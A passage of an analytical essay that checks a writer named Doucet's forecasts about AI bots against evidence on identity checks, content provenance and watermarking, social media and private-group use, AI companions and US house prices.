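An age check is a poor defence against fake people, because an adult who runs a thousand bots can pass it while a real 14-year-old fails. Doucet joked that platforms would demand passports because of bots, "for your own safety of course!" Platforms now check many more people in the name of safety, but age-check laws would probably have passed even if ChatGPT had never existed. British campaigns for age checks on pornography began several years before the essay.

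### The privacy objection

Collecting identity documents creates a target for hackers. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers had breached a contractor and might have obtained photographs of about 70,000 users' identity documents, many of which had been submitted to appeal decisions about users' ages. A person who avoids open networks for fear of such a leak has logged off because of identity checks rather than bots.

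*Personhood credentials* (2024) gives the standard reply, which is that governments or other trusted institutions could issue credentials that let people show websites they are human without disclosing any personal information. Anonymous credentials are already widely used. *Anonymous credentials*, a cryptography blog's guide, describes Privacy Pass, a standard used by Apple, the internet company Cloudflare and others. Similar methods can prove that someone is over a certain age without revealing their birthday. McConvey (2026) reported in *World releases open-source toolkit for privacy-preserving identity proofs* that World released free software for such proofs in September 2026.

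This answers the objection for the website, but somebody still has to examine the iris or passport to issue the credential. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, raised this issue in its *Advertencia* (2026), a formal warning to Tools for Humanity about its plan to resume scanning in Barcelona. The company maintained that it was not trying to identify anyone. The regulator replied that a code used to tell one person from all others may well be biometric data, which European law specially protects. It also doubted that users fully controlled data they could reach only through the company's app, and said the company had to consider alternatives that use no biometrics.

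The company postponed its relaunch after the warning, which PPC Land's *Spain's data regulator warns World's iris scan operator over GDPR risks* (2026) notes was neither a fine nor a finding that the company had broken the law. Thailand's regulator went further in November 2025, ordering World to delete more than 1.2 million iris records and stop operating in the country, according to DL News. People and regulators still have to trust the scanner, even though cryptography can keep a site from learning who its users are.

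### Signed records and watermarks

For photographs, videos and recordings, the main remedy is content provenance, a record attached to a file that shows how it was made and edited. The leading standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the record as a set of signed statements about a file's origin, its edits and any use of AI.

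A camera that supports the standard computes a digital fingerprint of the picture, puts it in the record and signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can recompute the fingerprint and check the signature. If someone changes a protected part of the picture, the fingerprints no longer match. An editing program that supports C2PA can add its changes to the record and sign it again. Other programs usually invalidate the record or remove it. Leica sold the first consumer camera with the feature in October 2023.

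A valid signature shows who signed the record and that nobody has altered it since. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) stresses that it doesn't show the record is true. For example, a C2PA camera pointed at a fake picture on a screen would still produce a validly signed photograph. The standard also lets some parts of a file go unchecked. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) criticises this and says that promoters have sometimes overstated what C2PA can do, which could lead the public to trust it too much.

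Removing a record is far easier than forging one. A screenshot doesn't carry the original file's record, and many social networks remove the record when a file is uploaded. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with a C2PA record to eight platforms. Only YouTube gave viewers any sign that the video was artificial, and they had to open the description to see it.

An honest user can lose the record as easily as a forger can delete it, so a missing record is not evidence that a file is fake. By the same formula as for unverified accounts, if half of all pictures are genuine and 5% of the genuine ones carry a camera's record, a picture without one still has a 48.7% chance of being genuine. If 95% of the genuine ones carried it, the chance would be under 5%. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) also concludes, without this calculation, that suspicion of files without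 a record makes sense only if nearly everything has one, which would require sites everywhere to preserve the records and users not to tamper with them.

Watermarks are harder to lose. Google's SynthID, for example, makes tiny changes to the pixels of an AI-generated image that people can't see but Google's detector can find. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) explains that a robust watermark survives most ordinary processing because it is part of the picture, and that it can point to a copy of the full record, so software can restore one that a platform has stripped. But watermarking works only for generators that apply it. A forger can use one that doesn't, so a picture without a watermark may be a photograph or the output of another company's model.

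Governments have begun to require such marks. China's rules, in force since September 2025, require visible labels on much AI-generated content and hidden ones in the file's data. Platforms must check for the hidden labels and mark unlabelled files as suspected AI output if they detect signs of AI. This helps cover unmarked files, but it relies on detectors that make errors. The EU's AI Act requires AI generators to mark their output in a form that software can read, and requires people who publish deepfakes to disclose them. The Act set these requirements to start in August 2026, though the European Commission later proposed extra time for generators already on the market.

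Labels on files offer little help with a friendly stranger who writes only text about trout.

### How the second prediction has fared

The surveillance half of the prediction has come true, in Britain and Australia at least, although child protection explains most of it.

The premium is much weaker. Companies are spending money on verification, and investors put $52 million into World's expansion in July 2026 (Dina, 2026, *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure*), which shows that they expect demand to grow. Few ordinary users have gone out of their way to prove they are human, and there is little evidence that users avoid people who haven't. But the betting market Doucet set up requires only an "increased" premium, and almost nobody held a proof of personhood in 2022, so he could reasonably count the prediction as correct at the end of 2027.

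In a small Manifold market titled *Which social media platforms will implement proof-of-humanity measures before 2026?*, the creator counted Facebook as a yes because of an identity check that the site already had. This was too lenient, because an old check is not evidence of a change.

The best support for the cause Doucet proposed comes from services that fake people directly threaten, such as Tinder, Zoom and Reddit. King adds the link-sharing site Digg, which shut down in 2026. King thinks it closed because it did not act fast enough to guarantee that its users were human. Reddit stayed open and checks only the accounts it suspects, which is closer to what Alexander expected than to a passport check for everyone.

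## Have people left open networks for private groups and offline life?

With so few people verified as human, users who distrust strangers online can still only avoid them, by talking to people they already know or by spending less time online. The best-known evidence of a retreat comes from the research company GWI, which analysed the habits of 250,000 adults in more than 50 countries for the Financial Times. The Irish Times' *Has social media finally peaked?* (2025) reports that people aged 16 and over in the developed world spent an average of two hours and 20 minutes a day on social platforms at the end of 2024, almost 10%, or about a quarter of an hour, less than in 2022. Teenagers and people in their twenties cut back the most, though FlowingData's *Passed peak social media, maybe* (2025) reports that 16- to 24-year-olds still spent more than two and a half hours a day.

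Social media use did not fall everywhere. *Has Social Media Usage Really Peaked?*, by the7stars, reports that it fell fastest in Asia-Pacific and more modestly in Europe but kept rising in North America, where by 2024 it was 15% higher than in Europe. In S&P Global's American surveys (2025), Gen Z adults' reported use also rose, from 4.5 hours a day in early 2023 to 5.1 hours in 2025.

British surveys differ even on whether use is rising or falling. IPA Touchpoints, which has people keep a diary for a week, recorded a rise from 1.29 to 1.54 hours a day in a single year. GWI instead asks people about their habits. A jump of nearly 20% in a year is large enough to raise doubts about the diaries too, so it is unclear whether British use has peaked.

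The timing of the GWI peak doesn't fit Doucet's prediction well. Social media use peaked in 2022, and ChatGPT appeared only at the end of November that year, so fear of chatbots may have added to the decline but can't have started it. The Financial Times column describes a smooth rise and fall over more than a decade. The share of people who use social platforms to keep up with friends, express themselves or meet new people has also fallen by more than a quarter, but that fall is measured from 2014, eight years before ChatGPT's release.

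### Meta, X and the newer networks

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, disclosed how people spend their time on its apps when it defended itself against a US Federal Trade Commission antitrust suit. The share of time spent on friends' posts fell from 22% in 2023 to 17% in 2025 on Facebook, and from 11% to 7% on Instagram. Ingram's *The social web is dying. Is that a good thing?* quotes a later filing in which Meta said that people spent most of their time on both apps watching videos, increasingly from accounts they did not follow.

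Meta had a reason to stress these numbers, since it was arguing that it was no longer mainly a social network and so had no monopoly on social networking. The numbers are also shares of total time spent, which may have grown. Total time would have had to rise by 29% on Facebook (22 ÷ 17) and 57% on Instagram (11 ÷ 7) for time spent on friends' posts to stay level. Growth that fast is unlikely, so people probably spend less time on friends' posts than they did in 2023.

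But they have turned towards strangers, which is the opposite of what Doucet expected. The lemons argument helps explain how a network can lose much of its conversation and still keep its audience. People can lose money, time or trust by answering a fake person, but watching a fake person's video takes only a few seconds, and they may enjoy it.

Meta has kept its audience. About 2.96 billion people used at least one of its apps each day in December 2022, and 3.58 billion did in December 2025. Ingram complains that this combined count doesn't show how each platform is doing. It would stay the same if everyone on Facebook moved to private WhatsApp groups. Revenue is a better guide to use of the open feeds, because Meta earns most of its money from ads there. It rose from $135 billion in 2023 to $201 billion in 2025, though Meta can also raise revenue by showing more ads or charging more for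 them.

The academic James O'Sullivan argued in the magazine Noema in 2025 that mass social media is nevertheless ending. World of Weird Things' *The prophets of social media's demise* (2025) summarizes his argument that AI slop, influencers chasing engagement and feeds that provoke outrage have ruined the big platforms, and that people will eventually quit because nobody is likely to reform them. The blog's reply is that people are indeed coming to hate social media but stay anyway.

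So far the reply fits the numbers better. Human Progress cites a 2025 survey by the consultancy Deloitte in which nearly a quarter of more than 4,000 Britons, and nearly a third of Gen Z, had deleted a social media app in the previous 12 months. These deletions don't necessarily mean people are leaving social media, because reinstalling an app takes a minute and a person can delete one while spending more time on another. As the7stars observes, someone can be frustrated by their screen time and still increase it every year.

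Evidence that AI drives people away is thin. Vigilance Security Magazine's *Social media fatigue in 2026* quotes a researcher named Diehm, who says Deloitte's Australian branch has explicitly linked a sharp decline in social media use to low-quality AI content. Diehm also blames age checks, aggressive advertising and the politics of the platforms' American owners. Leaving because the content is bad is also different from leaving because you can't tell whether the people you talk to are real.

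X is the clearest case of decline. S&P Global found that the share of Americans using it fell by four percentage points to 25% between 2023 and 2025, while Facebook gained ten points and Instagram eight. In Canada, Social Media Lab, a research group at Toronto Metropolitan University, found that X was the only major platform to decline. The share of Canadians with an account fell from 42% in 2020 to 40% in 2022 and 37% in 2025. The rate was one point a year both before and after Doucet's essay, with no sign of the acceleration he expected. The 2025 survey covered 1,500 people, so sampling error alone could account for a difference of two or three points.

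Doucet himself mentioned a rival explanation, that people were leaving Twitter (now X) because of Elon Musk, who bought it in October 2022. Ingram thinks many left-leaning users went to Bluesky because of Musk. People afraid of bots would have had little reason to choose Bluesky, where strangers can also open accounts and reply to one another. Bluesky had about 40 million accounts by late 2025, and Threads, Meta's copy of Twitter, reached 400 million monthly users in August 2025. Most of the people who left X for another network therefore seem to have chosen one that is also open.

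Doucet's first prediction has come true for X, and Twitter's old users have scattered to some extent. But the prediction has failed for the big open networks as a group, which have more users and more money than when he wrote.

### Private groups

WhatsApp passed three billion monthly users in 2025, up from two billion in 2020. Discord has grown from about 150 million to more than 200 million since around the time of the essay. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of American teenagers who used WhatsApp rose from 17% in 2022 to 23% in 2024, while use of most other platforms stayed flat or fell.

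S&P Global, however, found that Discord use among Americans fell one point between 2023 and 2025, and that use of Facebook Messenger, where people mostly talk to those they know, fell substantially. Much of WhatsApp's growth presumably comes from people getting their first smartphone or switching from text messages, neither of which involves leaving an open network. Discord is only partly private, since many of its communities admit anyone with a link. In *AI*, Doucet grouped it with Reddit as a place that bots could flood over time.

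Surveys rarely ask people why they moved to a private group, so most of the proposed reasons are commentators' interpretations. John Herrmann of New York magazine, whom Ingram quotes, thinks that users of chat apps want some control, privacy and recognisable social dynamics. The economics blogger Noah Smith thinks people do better in small groups than "thrown all together in one or two big rooms". Neither explanation depends on bots. Harassment is another old reason to leave a public forum. In a 2020 Pew survey, 41% of American adults said they had experienced it online. Short video has also displaced friends' posts, and Meta said in its filing that it introduced its recommended videos to compete with TikTok. People who still want news of their friends have to look for it elsewhere, often in a group chat.

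In an article for the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, one writer says she withdrew from social media during the pandemic because there was too much information. She glances at her Facebook feed about once a year but keeps the account because her family's group chats are on Messenger.

Doucet's forecast about multiplayer games for small groups of friends has held up well. Such games became so common that players coined a name for them, "friendslop". One of them, *Peak*, in which up to four people climb a mountain together, sold more than ten million copies within a few months of its release in June 2025. It costs less than $10 and is fun to watch on video streams, which probably explains its success better than fear of cheaters does. Games among strangers have not noticeably suffered. *Battlefield 6* sold seven million copies in its first three days in October 2025.

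The third prediction is therefore probably right about the outcome, since people do more of their personal talking in private. But this shift began before 2022, and nobody has shown that AI sped it up.

### Offline life

Many Americans say they want to spend less time on social media. In a May 2025 survey of nearly 1,000 Americans by the marketing company PartnerCentric, which Ingram cites, 41% planned to spend less time on social networks that year. About 35% of Gen Z respondents said they used software to block or limit their screen time, and 16% of all respondents had already quit at least one platform in 2025. Pew found that 45% of American teenagers thought they spent too much time on social media, up from 36% in 2022.

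Schools have acted on such worries. UNESCO counted 60 education systems with a ban on phones in schools at the end of 2023 and 79 a year later, about 40% of the world's total. These bans change behaviour, but governments and head teachers impose them on pupils, many of whom would rather keep their phones. Supporters of the bans, like supporters of the age limits on social media, talk about concentration, bullying and mental health.

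Sales of basic phones are a better sign of what people choose for themselves, and they are low. Counterpoint Research estimated that Americans bought about 2.8 million basic phones in 2023, roughly 2% of all handsets. Some of those buyers just wanted a phone that was cheap or easy to use.

Attendance at live events has grown much faster. The concert company Live Nation drew 121 million people in 2022 and 151 million in 2024. Part of that increase is recovery from the pandemic, and concertgoers bring their phones. The Offline Club is closer to what Doucet meant by a fetish. It began in Amsterdam in 2024 and spread to other cities. Its guests pay to attend, hand over their phones, and spend a few hours reading, drawing or talking.

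Americans spent about 35 minutes a day socialising in 2024, about the same as in 2022, according to the government's time-use survey. A large-scale revival of offline life would have raised that figure. The average could hide a revival in one group, but on present evidence offline culture has become more fashionable without changing how most people spend their days. This may still fit Doucet's prediction, which was only of a "resurgence" of offline culture.

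### AI companions and heavier use

Doucet also predicted that AI would pull some people deeper into the online world. Since then, chatbots that act as a friend or partner, known as AI companions, have become widely used. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, surveyed 1,060 American teenagers in 2025 and found that 72% had tried one and 52% used one at least a few times a month.

Most of this use is probably harmless or dull, and only a small part of chatbot use in general is for company. In an OpenAI study of ChatGPT messages up to mid-2025, about 2% concerned relationships or personal reflection, and 0.4% were games and role play. Still, OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. When the company withdrew its GPT-4o model in August 2025, some users protested as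 if they had lost a friend, and OpenAI quickly restored it for paying customers. That November, Character.AI, one of the most popular companion services, stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its characters, after lawsuits from parents who blamed it for their children's suicides or self-harm.

Doucet said only that "some people" would be drawn in, which made his fifth prediction one of the safer ones, and these cases are enough to make it correct.

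AI companions are a test of Doucet's assumption that AI cannot fully replace human contact. In experiments by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues, talking to an AI companion eased loneliness about as much as talking to another person did. The sessions were short, so the experiments don't show whether a chatbot can replace friends over several years.

MIT and OpenAI ran a longer trial, in which nearly 1,000 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it most ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. The researchers randomly assigned people to voice or text and to different kinds of conversation, but participants chose how long to use it. Lonely people may have used ChatGPT more, so the trial cannot establish that heavy use made them lonely.

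Among the teenagers who used AI companions in the Common Sense survey, 31% found the conversations at least as satisfying as those with real friends, but 80% still spent more time with their friends. For most people, then, Doucet's assumption has held so far. For a minority it may be failing, which would affect open networks in a way he did not discuss. Someone who gets enough company from a chatbot gains less from answering a stranger, so *b* is smaller in the formula for when answering is worthwhile. That person might stop talking to people on open networks even if they had no fear of bots and stayed online all day.

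### Offline cultures

The prediction that offline cultures will outcompete online ones cannot be judged by the end of 2027, because Doucet's examples cover far longer periods. He expected Mormons to be very successful "in the coming century" because he thought cultures that help young people find spouses would do well, and he added that the future is African.

He also didn't define "outcompete". A culture could have more children than its neighbours but lower incomes, or gain converts while its own young people leave. Even a clear lead in births wouldn't show that staying offline was the cause. Africa's population is young and its birth rates are high, so demographers expected rapid growth there long before chatbots, and many religious communities had larger families before the internet existed. To test the effect of staying offline, a researcher would need to track groups that were similar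 in faith, income and age but differed in how much they lived online, for a generation.

### House prices

Doucet's market on house prices requires a 25% rise by the end of 2027, measured by a US series on FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's data site. The average price was $542,900 in the third quarter of 2022, so Doucet set the target at $678,625. Reaching it requires growth of about 4.3% a year, which looked modest when he opened the market because the average had risen by 45%, or 7.8% a year, over the previous five years.

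Since then it has fallen. FRED's *Average Sales Price of Houses Sold for the United States (ASPUS)* gives $514,600 for the first quarter of 2026. TrendForce's *United States* (2026), which republishes the series, gives $502,000 for the second quarter and $494,400 for the third, 9% below the starting point. The average would have to rise 37% from there in five quarters to reach the target.

Monthly figures for new-home prices are also down. The average was $472,800 in September, 6.7% lower than a year earlier, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Monthly New Residential Sales, September 2026* (2026), though the margin of error was almost as large as the fall. Mortgage News Daily's *Highest New Home Sales in Nearly a Year* (2026) puts the October average at $459,900, down 12.1% in a year. In December 2025, bettors still gave the market a 26% chance of resolving "yes", but it now looks almost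 certain to resolve "no".

The typical American home hasn't necessarily lost value, because the series covers only newly built houses, and the average changes whenever builders sell smaller houses or build in cheaper places. The U.S. Census Bureau warns about this in *Monthly New Residential Sales, July 2026* (2026). Bill McBride, who writes the CalculatedRisk newsletter, blames the changing mix of houses for the 15% fall in the median new-house price from its peak (*New Home Sales Increase to 701,000 Annual Rate in October*, 2026).

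Prices of existing homes, which make up most of the market, have risen. The median price of an existing single-family home was $398,500 in the third quarter of 2022 (National Association of Realtors, 2022) and $426,800 three years later (National Association of Realtors, 2025). That 7% rise is far short of 25% and slightly less than the roughly 9% rise in consumer prices over the same period. In the second quarter of 2026, the median was 1.5% higher than a year before (National Association of Realtors, *Home prices increased in 80% of metro areas*, 2026). The Case-Shiller index, which tracks repeat sales of the same houses and so largely avoids distortion from changes in the mix of homes sold, rose 2.1% in the year to September 2026. Inflation was 3.7%, and house prices had been falling in real terms for 16 months (McBride (2026), in *Case-Shiller*).

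Interest rates affect all of these prices. A household that can pay $2,000 a month on a 30-year mortgage can borrow about $474,000 at 3%, roughly the rate during the pandemic, but only $301,000 at 7%. Veiga (2026) reports in *US home sales slumped in October to slowest pace* that the average rate reached 7.4% in early October 2026, after the war with Iran raised oil prices and expectations of inflation. Prices haven't fallen nearly as far as borrowing power, partly because few owners are selling. Lichtenberg (2026) adds in *Existing home sales just hit their lowest level since 2010* that almost nobody is in foreclosure, unlike in 2010, so few owners are forced to sell.

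Interest rates can move prices so much that the prediction market would be a weak test of Doucet's theory whichever way it resolved. If rates had dropped back to 3%, the market might have resolved in his favor without anyone logging off. The bettors seem to have understood this, since their comments are mainly about the Federal Reserve and inflation.

A fairer test would compare price growth in dense neighbourhoods with plenty of amenities, where Doucet expected people who log off to gather, with growth elsewhere. City figures are only a rough guide. In the year to September 2026, Case-Shiller prices rose 6.9% in Chicago and 5.8% in New York but fell 1.9% in Seattle. *D.C. region home values flat over past year* (McCaffrey, 2026) reports that the median in the Washington region slipped 0.2% in the year to the third quarter. Lawrence Yun, the Realtors' chief economist, attributed similar regional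 gaps in 2025 to how much builders had built. Gains were stronger in the Northeast, where supply is tight, and declines were mostly in the South, where supply is looser.

However, the prices of existing homes, unadjusted for inflation, have kept rising, so Doucet could lose the market on house prices and still count the seventh prediction as correct.
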